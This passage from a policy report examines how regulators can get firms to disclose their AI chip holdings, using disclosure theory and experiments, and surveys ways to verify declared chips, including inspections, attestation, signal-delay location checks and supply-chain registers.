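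*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds that, across many models, unravelling stops when outsiders do not know how much evidence a sender has and the sender cannot prove that it has none. According to *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022), disclosure is also partial when a certifier maximises its profit, because it designs its service so that only a fraction of sellers become informed. A regulator seeking transparency would prefer a less precise certificate, because more sellers would obtain it and more would disclose the result. A regulator might therefore learn more from certificates that place nearly every firm in a broad capacity band than from exact counts that few firms commission.

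### Disclosure that costs something

Firms have to pay auditors and staff to prepare a disclosure, and they may also lose business if competitors learn their plans. Verrecchia (1983) introduced such a cost into the theory. Take the same range of capacities, assume that every firm has evidence, and let disclosure cost *c*, measured in the same units as capacity. If firms below *x* stay silent, the ministry estimates *x*/2 for them. A firm at the dividing line gets *x* − *c* if it discloses and *x*/2 if it does not. These are equal when

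*x* = 2*c*.

If disclosure harms a firm as much as being thought 10,000 chips smaller, all firms with fewer than 20,000 chips stay silent. The ministry correctly infers that the silent firms average 10,000 chips, but it cannot tell a firm with 1,000 from one with 19,000. If disclosure harms a firm at least as much as being thought 50,000 chips smaller, even the largest firm stays silent.

Better outside information can make firms less forthcoming. A firm larger than the typical silent firm expects satellite images or supplier records to raise the ministry's estimate anyway, so it has less reason to pay for disclosure. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that where disclosure is costly, the party receiving the information can end up worse off with additional informants or better external data. It also shows that, under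 some conditions, the presence of other informants leads each to reveal more if the cost falls on concealing or falsifying information. Regulators therefore have a reason to make disclosure cheap and penalise concealment before they spend heavily on independent estimates.

### Decisions with a cut-off

The ministry in the example adjusts the power supply to each small change in its estimate. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) identifies this continuous response as a crucial assumption behind unravelling, because a firm has no reason to reveal more once further good news would not change the decision. In many public decisions, however, a firm either qualifies or does not.

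Suppose the ministry connects any firm whose estimated capacity is at least 70,000 chips, and capacities are again spread evenly up to 100,000. If every firm disclosed its exact capacity, 30 percent would qualify. But firms above 40,000 could all prove only that they have at least 40,000. Their average is 70,000, so the ministry would connect all of them, twice as many as under full disclosure. A firm with 95,000 chips could pull the others' average below 70,000 by disclosing its exact figure, but it would gain nothing because it already has its connection.

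Full disclosure is still possible, because the ministry could read "at least 40,000" with Milgrom's extreme scepticism or announce that it will accept only exact counts. But a scheme with a single cut-off and loosely worded certificates lets medium-sized firms pass as large ones.

### How people interpret silence

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested in a laboratory whether people are as suspicious as the theory requires. One player had private information and chose whether to disclose it, and another then responded to what was disclosed or left out. According to the instructions, players communicated only through computer terminals and earned cash that depended on their own decisions, other people's decisions and chance.

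Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so the unravelling stopped partway. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback, which a safety regulator may never get. A VoxEU column concludes that policymakers should help customers understand how to interpret silence.

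Small firms can benefit from staying silent even if only a minority of investors are credulous. Suppose a quarter of investors ignore a firm's silence and assume it has the overall average of 50,000 chips, while the rest correctly infer the average among silent firms. Firms with fewer than 20,000 chips then stay silent. The credulous quarter estimates that each has 50,000 chips and the others estimate 10,000, so the average estimate is 20,000, twice the silent firms' true average. In Dye's model, outsiders' estimates of silent firms are right on average, but here they are too high on average.

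Food labels show a similar pattern outside the laboratory. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau et al., 2026) summarises field research in which makers of healthier products tended to disclose nutritional information voluntarily, while makers of less healthy ones often did not. Demand shifted when labels became mandatory, so buyers evidently had not already inferred everything from the missing labels. However, food is a simpler product than a computing fleet, and shoppers give each label less thought than a specialised agency would give a declaration.

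A firm may also stay silent because it is confident. Harbaugh and To (2005) consider a receiver who already has some information about the sender. The weakest senders with good news then have the most to gain from announcing it, so an announcement can make a sender look bad. They tested this by looking at which academics call themselves "Dr" or "Professor" in voicemail greetings and on course syllabi. By the same logic, a small AI firm might advertise its 5,000 chips while a cloud company that everyone knows is very large sees no need to give a figure. A regulator that treated every silence as proof of small capacity would badly underestimate the cloud company.

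### Investors and regulators listening at once

Investors and safety regulators both see a public capacity figure. Investors may reward a firm for having a large fleet, but regulators may impose more duties on it. Whether the firm wants to look large depends on which audience matters more to it, and outsiders may not know that.

Another example has six firms, two of each size in the first. In each pair, one firm cares mainly about investors and wants to look large, and the other cares mainly about regulation and wants to look small. We assume for now that every firm can prove its exact capacity. The investor-minded firm with 100,000 chips and the regulation-minded firm with 20,000 both disclose. The investor-minded firm with 20,000 and the regulation-minded firm with 100,000 stay silent, and the middle pair have no strong reason to do either. An observer's best estimate for a silent firm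 is 60,000 chips, which is off by 40,000 for both the smallest and the largest silent firms. Being more sceptical of silent firms doesn't improve the estimate, because some stay silent to hide a small capacity and others to hide a large one.

Confidential reporting avoids part of this problem. In the Texas audit, nearly all developers answered the grid operator in confidence, but few were willing to publish their answers. But a firm can give each agency a different answer if the agencies do not compare the answers they receive.

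The capacity a firm advertises to investors can help a safety regulator check the firm's own declarations. A firm that has let its lenders count 80,000 chips cannot credibly declare 50,000 afterwards, unless it has since sold some or stopped renting them. The lenders' count is only a minimum, because the firm may have other chips that it did not need to show them.

### When firms want to look small

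Suppose all three original firms want to look small because a safety regulator imposes duties that cost a firm 100 dollars a year for each chip the regulator believes it has. If the firms could prove their exact capacities, unravelling would run in the opposite direction. The firm with 20,000 chips would disclose first and the firm with 60,000 next, and the regulator would infer that the silent firm was the largest.

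The smallest firm can let inspectors count its 20,000 chips, but the other two can show 20,000 chips as well.

| Chips shown | Firms that could show them | Firms ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | All three | None |
| 60,000 | The firms with 60,000 and 100,000 | The firm with 20,000 |
| 100,000 | The firm with 100,000 | The firms with 20,000 and 60,000 |

Showing chips proves that a firm has at least that many, but not that it has no more. Suppose firms have 20,000, 60,000 and 100,000 chips. None wants to show more than 20,000, so they pool, meaning that they all show the same number and the regulator cannot tell them apart. The regulator estimates that each has 60,000 chips and charges each 6 million dollars a year. With accurate figures, they would pay 2 million, 6 million and 10 million. The smallest firm therefore overpays by 4 million, and the largest saves 4 million by hiding 80,000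 chips.

The safety regulator cannot solve this by assuming the worst. That worked for the ministry because silent applicants could correct the assumption by showing more chips. If the safety regulator assumes that every firm has 100,000 chips until it proves otherwise, no firm can correct the assumption by showing chips. All three firms pay 10 million dollars, and the regulator still does not know how many chips each one has.

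In economic theory, whether firms reveal their capacity depends on what evidence they can provide. *Strategic Information Revelation* (Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura, 1990) gives sufficient conditions for players to reveal everything when they can make certifiable statements to one another before a game. For the three firms, the essential condition is that each can make a certifiable statement that no firm with worse news could also make. When firms want to look large, a firm with 60,000 chips can certify "I have at least 60,000 chips" by showing them, which the firm with 20,000 cannot do. When they want to look small, it would have to certify "I have at most 60,000 chips", and a count of chips cannot prove that. *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet, 2014) identifies a class of games in which full revelation is possible if and only if the available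 evidence is rich enough.

*Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) distinguishes full verifiability, where every type can prove exactly what it is, from partial verifiability, where one type can always imitate another. Chip counts give only partial verifiability, because a larger firm can always imitate a smaller one but not the reverse. Milgrom's model avoids this difficulty by assuming that the buyer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know." He acknowledged that this assumption was extreme. He thought one promising way to relax it was to let the number of pieces of data vary without the buyer being able to verify that number, but he did not pursue the idea. A compute regulator is in much the same position as that buyer, because it does not know how many data centres a firm uses.

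Huang and Lee (2026), in *Certifying Priority in Evidence-Based Allocation*, study the same gap in public housing. An applicant may gain priority for having a disability and for having no disqualifying record as a tenant. A medical document can prove the disability but not the clean tenancy record. They show that an authority can certify a group only if every member has some piece of evidence that no outsider could submit. Firms with at least 60,000 chips meet this condition, but firms with at most 20,000 do not, because the largest firm can reproduce any evidence a small one submits.

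More paperwork of the same kind does not help. In one of their examples, an applicant can prove a disability and a clean record with separate documents, but the authority accepts either document alone and so admits people who have only one. The authority could solve this by reading both facts together in a single certificate. But a compute regulator gains nothing by reading all of a small firm's delivery notes and inspection reports together, because a large firm could produce an equally good set for 20,000 of its chips.

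Huang and Lee also conclude that an authority with inadequate evidence should keep a privilege only for the largest part of the intended group that it can certify. If a lighter safety regime is reserved for firms with at most 20,000 chips, and chip counts are the only evidence, the regulator cannot certify any firm as eligible. It must either give up the lighter regime or accept that some large firms will use it.

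Small honest firms would benefit from better evidence. The firm with 20,000 chips would pay up to 4 million dollars a year for a way to prove that it has no others. If it succeeded, the regulator would raise its estimate for the remaining two firms to 80,000 chips each, and the firm with 60,000 could then save 2 million dollars by proving its own total. Unravelling would start again, this time with the smallest firm. This requires methods for proving that a declaration includes every chip the firm controls.

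### What a legal duty changes

If the law requires every firm to declare its capacity, the regulator no longer has to interpret silence. Firms without records have to create them. A firm can no longer stay silent to save the cost of disclosure or to keep one of its audiences from drawing a conclusion it dislikes. The credulous investors in the earlier example get a figure instead of having to guess. Some firms may welcome the requirement, since Harbaugh and To find that disclosure that is mandated or made by a third party can help a sender who fears looking too eager.

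A disclosure duty with a threshold still lets some firms stay silent. If only firms with more than 50,000 chips have to declare, the regulator cannot tell whether a firm that files nothing is below the threshold or breaking the law. The regulator could ask every firm that buys or rents AI chips in large numbers to file, even if only to confirm that it is below the threshold. This confirmation is hard to check, but it at least puts the firm's claim on record.

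A legal duty to disclose does not ensure that a firm declares all its chips. The firm with 100,000 chips can still declare only 20,000 and support that figure with genuine serial numbers, invoices and an inspection. Huang and Lee argue that even an instruction to "submit all evidence" is ineffective when the authority cannot verify that a submission is complete. The regulator would therefore see the same three declarations as it did when disclosure was voluntary.

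The duty still changes the consequences if someone later finds undisclosed chips. A firm that discloses 20,000 chips and hides another 80,000 may have broken no rule under a voluntary scheme, but under a mandatory one it has made a false declaration, which an employee can report and a court can punish. How much this deters a firm depends on the chance of discovery, which a legal duty alone does little to raise.

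Mandatory disclosure can also change behaviour in unintended ways. Erlei and colleagues mention public report cards on healthcare providers, which influenced patients' choices but also led providers to select patients by risk. A firm that must declare only the chips in its own buildings might similarly move capacity into rented buildings.

### An experiment with partial and full disclosure

Erlei and colleagues tested how well people use disclosed information. They recruited 330 people for a simulated market of AI systems, some of which were "lemons", products whose poor quality the buyer cannot see. Each participant made 30 decisions about skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews that might be fake. For each decision, they could use their own judgment or delegate to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right about 90 percent of the time and lemons about 15 percent. Each correct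 answer earned 30 coins.

Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, depending on the group. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others got partial disclosure, an accuracy label that was high for every good system but also for a third of the lemons. Another 30 people faced nine lemons with full disclosure, which added a data-quality label that identified the lemons with high accuracy labels.

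Partial disclosure did not make people delegate more often, but it helped them choose better systems. It raised earnings by about 36 coins per ten decisions with three lemons and by about 24 with six. With nine lemons, the gain was 8 coins and was not statistically significant. The gain shrank largely because seven of the eight systems with a high label are good when there are three lemons, but only one of the four is good when there are nine.

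A regulator can apply the same arithmetic to inspections. If every honest firm passes an inspection and a third of the firms that hide chips also pass, a pass is reassuring when concealment is rare but much less so when it is common. A count of declared chips gives weaker evidence than the accuracy label. A firm that hides chips elsewhere can pass the count as reliably as an honest firm, so the regulator learns nothing about concealment from a pass.

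Full disclosure worked much better than partial disclosure in the market with nine lemons. It raised earnings by about 91 coins per ten decisions compared with no disclosure. Participants still delegated only 57.7 percent of their decisions, even though they could identify a system that was right nine times out of ten. By making the rest themselves, they gave up an average of 147 coins, or nearly a fifth of what they could have earned. Erlei and colleagues suggest that participants were overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted the systems.

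In the experiment, the researchers decided what to disclose and no seller could withhold anything. The experiment therefore tests only the people who receive information and cannot show whether firms would volunteer their capacity. The results do suggest that an agency could put too much weight on its own guesses even with complete and accurate declarations.

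## Checking the chips a firm declares

Suppose a firm declares 100,000 AI chips and gives the regulator a list with the serial number and address of each one. The regulator needs to confirm that the chips exist, work and are at those addresses. Such checks can expose an inflated total or a diverted chip, but not chips that the firm left off the list.

Most practical thinking about such checks comes from export control. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes methods that the Bureau of Industry and Security could start using within about a year. The Bureau could apply them itself or leave the work to exporters or outside auditors, although the United States has no system yet for accrediting such auditors. The table gives the paper's ratings for the methods that deal with location.

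| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive |
| Inspection by fixed camera | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random requests to return a chip | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
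| Location check by signal delay | Novel | High | Not invasive |

An established method is one that inspectors already use, whether for export control or for another purpose such as nuclear safeguards. A relatively established method would need some adaptation, and a novel one is not currently used in verification. Avellar and Grunewald rated effectiveness against well-funded organisations linked to a state, companies that buy through shell firms, and brokers whose business is reselling chips to forbidden buyers. "High" means that all three would find the method difficult to evade, "medium" that a sophisticated opponent could evade it, and "low" that a moderately resourced opponent could defeat it alone. The access rating reflects how far inspectors need to enter a firm's buildings or see its internal systems and confidential information.

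The two researchers based these ratings on their own judgment and did not test any of the methods. At least two of the "high" ratings look generous.

### Following the paperwork

An auditor can pick a random sample of chips and use documents to trace each one from the manufacturer to the building where it should be. The auditor compares the export licence with the invoice, the purchase order and the buyer's statement of intended use, to see whether the parties, quantities and destinations agree. Carrier tracking data, the bill of lading (a document that describes a shipment and travels with it) and the receiving warehouse's log then show whether the goods moved as declared.

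Delivery records can prove at best that a chip arrived, not that it is still there. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* relays a Bloomberg report about servers in a Shanghai data centre that contained Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. The server builder Gigabyte confirmed that the machines had originally gone to a customer in Malaysia, so the records of that delivery could have been genuine.

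Paper trails are also easy to lose because chips may pass through a server builder, one of a few large distributors and any of many small resellers. US officials may need a foreign government's help to see a reseller's records. Firms can also forge documents or hide behind obscure corporate structures. Avellar and Grunewald expect the method to work only against opponents of low to moderate sophistication.

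Document tracing is still useful because it requires no access to the data centre and produces the list of serial numbers that inspectors need. The Bureau's own records are a poor substitute because they add up shipments over time and do not show what a site holds today. Foreign data centres with validated end-user status, a special approval, must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, but the Bureau's general record-keeping rules do not require such logs.

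### Counting chips in the building

Before an on-site inspection, the firm sends the inspectors its chips' serial numbers, a map of the racks, its delivery logs and the names of the staff who will accompany them. The inspectors then choose a random sample of chips, read the serial numbers and compare them with the firm's list and the site's equipment database. They photograph what they find, recording the time and place in each image. If the chips are running, one visit can establish that they exist, work and are in the right place. Even without the list, inspectors can notice that a building is too small for the number of chips it supposedly holds.

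Inspections require travel, trained staff and access to rooms that firms prefer to keep private, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them mainly for high-risk exports. Inspectors can also be deceived. US prosecutors alleged in a 2026 indictment that people affiliated with the server maker Super Micro used non-working replica servers at an inspection in place of equipment that had already gone to China.

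In the economic models, evidence cannot be forged, but anyone can print a serial number on a sticker, so inspectors have to make forgery difficult. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identity of the staff who meet them, examine labels for signs of tampering and confirm that the equipment operates. A chip that can identify itself cryptographically gives stronger proof than any label. An inspection may deserve its "high" rating if it includes these steps, but not if inspectors only read the stickers.

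The firm should also have little time to prepare. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a US bill on chip smuggling calls only for "periodic" audits, which could take place on predictable dates. Rehman points out that firms could move incriminating objects off the site before the auditors arrive. A firm with fewer chips than it declared could do the reverse and borrow some for the day. Checking individual serial numbers makes borrowing harder, if the numbers are genuine.

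### How many chips to check

Inspectors do not need to examine all 100,000 chips. Suppose 5 percent of them are missing. A chip chosen at random is then present with probability 0.95, and the probability that 59 randomly chosen chips are all present is

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048.

The inspectors therefore find at least one gap with a probability of about 95 percent. In general, if a share *m* of the declared chips is missing, the number of checks *n* needed for a 95 percent chance of finding a gap is

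*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *m*), rounded up.

| Share missing | Chips missing from a fleet of 100,000 | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 10,000 | 29 |
| 5 percent | 5,000 | 59 |
| 1 percent | 1,000 | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 100 | about 3,000 |

The number of checks needed to detect a given percentage of missing chips barely depends on the size of the fleet, as long as the fleet is much larger than the sample. Fifty-nine checks are about as likely to detect a 5 percent gap among a million chips as among 100,000, but 5 percent of a million is 50,000 chips. It makes more sense to choose the sample size based on how many missing chips would be serious. At 40 percent utilisation, 5,000 H100s would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about two months, so a regulator that cares about that threshold may want to detect smaller gaps. If 1,000 chips are missing from a fleet of 100,000, 59 checks have only a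 45 percent chance of detecting the gap.

The calculation assumes that the inspectors draw from the whole list and that the firm cannot predict their choice. Missing chips are likely to be clustered, because a firm that diverts chips tends to take whole servers or racks. Inspectors who check 59 chips in one hall may therefore learn nothing about an empty hall next door. A random sample from the whole list could send them to ten buildings, which is expensive.

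The calculation also assumes that inspectors notice whenever a chip they check is missing. If they mistake half of all replicas for real chips, the chance of finding a gap with 59 checks falls to 78 percent, and they need 119 checks to bring it back to 95 percent. If they mistake every replica for a real chip, no sample is large enough. A regulator may therefore gain more from examining each chip properly than from examining more chips.

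A single missing chip does not prove diversion, since it may have failed and been sent for repair. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year. If each replacement left a gap for a month, inspectors making 59 checks would find such a gap only about 2 percent of the time. They therefore have good reason to ask for a repair record when a chip is missing, and they should accept one as an explanation.

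### Inspecting by video

Remote inspection saves auditors from travelling to the data centre. In one version, fixed cameras there send an encrypted live stream to the auditor. Each camera holds a cryptographic identity in its hardware, so the auditor knows which device recorded the footage. Each camera is also in view of another, which would record any attempt to tamper with it. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors nuclear material with cameras in tamper-indicating containers.

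In the other version, the firm's staff carry a camera through the building while the auditor tells them where to go and which racks to open. The auditor may also ask them to hold up a code, which makes it harder to play an old recording.

Video can show that equipment with certain labels was in front of a camera at a certain time. It is weaker evidence that the chips work, because the auditor mostly sees screens that the firm controls. Proof of the location depends on data that the camera embeds in the footage. Avellar and Grunewald worry most about software that could replace the live feed with a synthetic one showing a compliant facility. They suggest adding laser scanners that detect movement around the guarded equipment, so that anyone trying to cheat would have to fool several systems at once.

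A replica server is a simpler threat, because it may look just like a real one on video and the auditor cannot touch it. Finding suitable cameras is also difficult. The nuclear agency's camera models are not commercially available, and Avellar and Grunewald could not confirm that the most promising commercial model records time and location. They consider fixed cameras intrusive only during setup, but a firm whose staff work in front of them every day may disagree.

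### Asking for a chip back

A regulator can also have the firm send chips in for inspection. It picks serial numbers at random and gives the firm 24 to 48 hours to send those chips by an established courier to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there check the chips and send them back. A late or missing chip leads to an investigation.

Like an inspection, a successful return proves that a physical chip exists. It also shows that the chip was close enough to arrive in time, but it doesn't show that the chip works unless somebody switches it on. The firm has to give up a few chips temporarily, but no inspector enters its building.

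The burden would probably be small. At the replacement rate in the supercomputing study, a firm with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year anyway, and 59 return requests would increase that by 13 percent. But removing one chip may be more disruptive in newer systems that link dozens of chips in a single rack. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the Bureau could lend replacements while the originals are away.

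A chip can cross several borders in 48 hours, so the courier's record of where it collected the package matters almost as much as the deadline. The Bureau would also need a registry of chips and their owners, and the receiving offices would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a replica or a switched serial number. Avellar and Grunewald propose starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

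### Chips that identify themselves

An attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity or state. Each chip contains its own unique secret key. When a server sends the chip a new random number, the chip can use this key to sign a reply that no other chip could produce. A recorded reply can't be reused because the number changes each time.

Nvidia offers attestation through Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring its data-centre chips. The operator installs a small program on its machines. According to a technical post by Nvidia, this program collects measurements of the chip's configuration, which the chip signs with a certificate that traces back to Nvidia. A separate Nvidia service compares the measurements with expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand.

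Passing attestation is good evidence that a genuine Nvidia chip with unaltered firmware was switched on and able to respond. A replica with the right label would fail. But the chip would return the same signed response in Virginia and in Shanghai, so attestation alone does not establish location. Avellar and Grunewald treat attestation as the basis for location checks that use signal delay and as a way to confirm what an inspector has read from a label, and they do not rate it separately.

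The method is more mature for single chips than for large systems. Intel (2026) documents its own service for attesting Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips, so Nvidia need not be the only company verifying the answers. Fleet Intelligence monitors the H100's generation but offers attestation only for the two newer ones, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. In a talk at the CC Summit (2026), a conference on confidential computing, the speakers said it is a challenge to attest dozens of processors and switches in a rack as one trusted system.

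Attestation is only as reliable as the key and the firmware. If somebody copies the key out of a chip, another device can answer in its place. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines which methods would hold up against a state determined to conceal violations. It concludes that the security features in today's chips leave unsolved technical problems, including suppliers that one side does not trust, and that parties could probably circumvent these features until much more research and adversarial testing is done. The paper considers a more ambitious use, in which chips also record what they compute, but a simple identity check relies on some of the same protections. A regulator dealing with an ordinary commercial firm can probably trust attestation more than two rival governments could.

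### Locating a chip by signal delay

A signed reply can also limit how far away a chip is. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a server sends a challenge and the chip's signed reply arrives 10 milliseconds later, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way. The chip is therefore within

5 × 200 = 1,000 km

of the server.

This calculation assumes that the server is where the regulator thinks it is and that nobody has tampered with its clock. It also assumes that only the chip holds its key, since otherwise a device next to the server could answer for the chip. Finally, it assumes that the signal travels no faster than it would in ordinary fibre. Radio signals travel faster through air, at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious regulator would extend the limit to 1,500 km.

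The calculation works even if the cable is indirect or the chip takes time to reply, because these delays make the chip seem farther away than it is. If the chip took 4 of the 10 milliseconds to prepare its answer, it would be within 600 km.

A firm can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. If the firm has to prove that a chip is within 1,000 km of Singapore, delaying the reply only makes the chip fail the test. A system that estimates the most likely location from typical internet delays is easier to fool. Avellar and Grunewald note that an evader could send traffic by a roundabout route to obscure a chip's location, or use unusually fast private connections to make it appear to be elsewhere. An evader could also take over the servers that measure the delay.

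How useful a 1,000 km limit is to a regulator depends on where the server is. A 1,000 km radius around Singapore includes peninsular Malaysia but not mainland China. The same radius around Hanoi includes a large part of southern China, so a server there would need a much faster reply to establish which side of the border a chip is on. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want a dense network of servers near countries with a high risk of diversion.

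Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the best achievable accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). By the arithmetic above, the round trip would have to take about a third of a millisecond. Delay checks are better at confirming a chip's country than its address, because even this accuracy would not let the regulator tell neighbouring data centres apart. The regulator also would not know who was using the chip.

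These checks are cheap compared with inspections. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under 1 million dollars to develop the firmware and 2.5 million to 12.5 million dollars a year to run the servers. Researchers have built a rudimentary version for the H100. The checks work only when a chip is installed and connected, so they can't detect a chip that disappears between the factory and the data centre.

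Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness "high", but they also describe ways to evade it, some of which are open to a well-funded opponent. By their own definitions, "medium" seems closer. "Not invasive" is also debatable if operators must run a vendor's program on every machine. However, Avellar and Grunewald do not rely on the method alone. They would use delay checks continuously, add video at intervals and send inspectors when something looks wrong.

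### Location laws and software in late 2026

The main US proposal on chip location is the Chip Security Act, which had not become law by early December 2026. The bill as introduced would have given the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on covered chips. Later drafts were looser. A July 2025 House text would have allowed periodic audits, or certifications by US companies that all their chips were accounted for, in place of delay checks.

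The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Rehman notes that the revised bill extended the deadline to one year and let the Commerce Department choose the method. The department could therefore satisfy the bill with scheduled audits and no location software.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders have since agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which has passed every year for half a century. She says the bill would direct the department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.

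The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, disagreed. He said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could track its chips, though they put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

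The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law doubts that location checks would be reliable at scale and fears that they would give attackers a new way into the chips. It compares the checks to the Clipper chip, a US encryption device from the 1990s with built-in access for the authorities. A researcher found a serious flaw in that device. The comparison fits best with mechanisms that can control a chip. Nvidia describes its monitoring program as read-only and has published the source code, so outsiders can look for weaknesses.

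Nvidia's location software was optional for customers at first. It estimates which country a chip is in from attestation data and the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, according to a Reuters report cited in Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neocloud" providers (companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Nvidia also said it would continue to check products at customers' sites after delivery.

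If Nvidia enforces the requirement, a voluntary form of evidence will become a condition of doing business. Voltgrid News points out that the company has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to providers that refuse. Nvidia says the software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but nobody outside the company has checked that figure. Even if each GPU counted as two H100s, the total would be less than 2 percent of the world stock that Epoch AI had counted. The requirement also does not apply to American cloud companies, which operate many of the chips that a US safety regulator would most want to verify.

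## Showing that no chips have been left out

Inspections, attestations and location checks all start from the firm's own list of chips, so they cannot reveal any it left off. To prove that the list is complete, a firm would have to show that no other building in the world holds chips it controls. No firm can do that, so most of the evidence has to come from outsiders, such as manufacturers, utilities and permit offices, or from the firm's own employees.

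### Why detection fails first

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) considers how states could enforce an international agreement that limits AI development by controlling chips. It divides the task into three problems: stopping monitored facilities from breaking the rules (escape), ensuring that new chips go only to monitored facilities (uncontrolled acquisition), and finding existing chips that nobody has declared (hidden capacity). A regulator that wants complete declarations has to deal with uncontrolled acquisition and hidden capacity, while escape concerns the use of chips it already knows about.

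Koopmanschap and Barten examine how well each solution works as the amount of compute needed for a violation shrinks. Monitoring known facilities becomes more expensive because more of them matter, but it still works, since inspectors watch each chip individually and could have the power cut off as a last resort. Controlling new chips also remains possible, because so few companies make them that governments could halt production in the worst case. Detection has no such fallback, and it gets harder because smaller facilities look more like ordinary buildings, which are far more numerous. They therefore expect detection to fail first, and write that without it "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show".

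The number of chips needed for a given capability could fall quickly. If better algorithms keep halving the compute required every nine months, a developer that needs 100,000 H100s today would need only 10,000 in about two and a half years and 1,000 in five.

This ranking may overrate the other two solutions. Koopmanschap and Barten treat both as technically sufficient, although they acknowledge that parts of each remain unsolved. They also leave out legal and commercial obstacles, which could stop a regulator well before technical limits do.

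### Following chips from the factory

The supply chain for AI chips depends on unusually few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. A regulator with access to these companies' records could know how many chips exist before any reach a customer. It could then follow each chip through testing, packaging and installation.

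Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect tracking chips to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Covert sites may be hard to find, and advances in distributed training could let many small sites train a model together. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each would hold 100,000 in total, yet each site might go unnoticed. A complete chip register would count all 100,000, however widely the owner had spread them.

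Koopmanschap and Barten find no facility size at which chip tracking stops working, because it follows individual chips, though losses in transit matter more when a violation requires fewer chips. They consider secret chip factories infeasible for now. The main weakness is that a register covers only chips made after it begins, unless owners declare their older ones.

As new chips are sold, the share of computing power from chips sold before the register began would fall fairly fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grows at a similar rate, the older chips would make up 40 percent of all computing power after one year and 16 percent after two. However, their number would fall only as they wore out, and better algorithms would let their owners do more with them each year.

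A regulator also has to check the manufacturers' figures. Epoch AI estimates how many wafers and how much packaging and memory each designer's chips require, and compares the results with the total supply. A regulator with the suppliers' sales records could make a similar comparison and notice if a designer had bought memory for far more chips than it reported. The comparison would probably miss small omissions, because such comparisons rely on estimates. Nvidia and AMD, for instance, report their inventories in dollars rather than chips, so Epoch AI converts them using estimated production costs.

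### Tracing chips to their owners

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to estimate that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these (78 percent) to the companies that own them, and identified the facilities that house about 3 million (15 percent).

The 20.2 million total looks like a figure in H100-equivalents and is almost certainly not a count of physical chips. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million to China, or 5.5 percent of the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the Chinese share of computing power at just over 5 percent and Google's 5 million H100-equivalents at roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. H100-equivalents suit comparisons of computing power, but a register has to count physical chips, so it would list a Google TPUv7 as one chip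 rather than as 2.3 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI traces chips by dividing estimated sales among customers, not by following each chip to its buyer. For Nvidia, it uses the company's statements that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, analysts' estimates of each customer's share, and those customers' spending on equipment. The result shows roughly how many chips Microsoft or Meta bought, but not where they are or whether the owner has declared them. A large company could leave a whole building out of its declaration without changing its share in these estimates.

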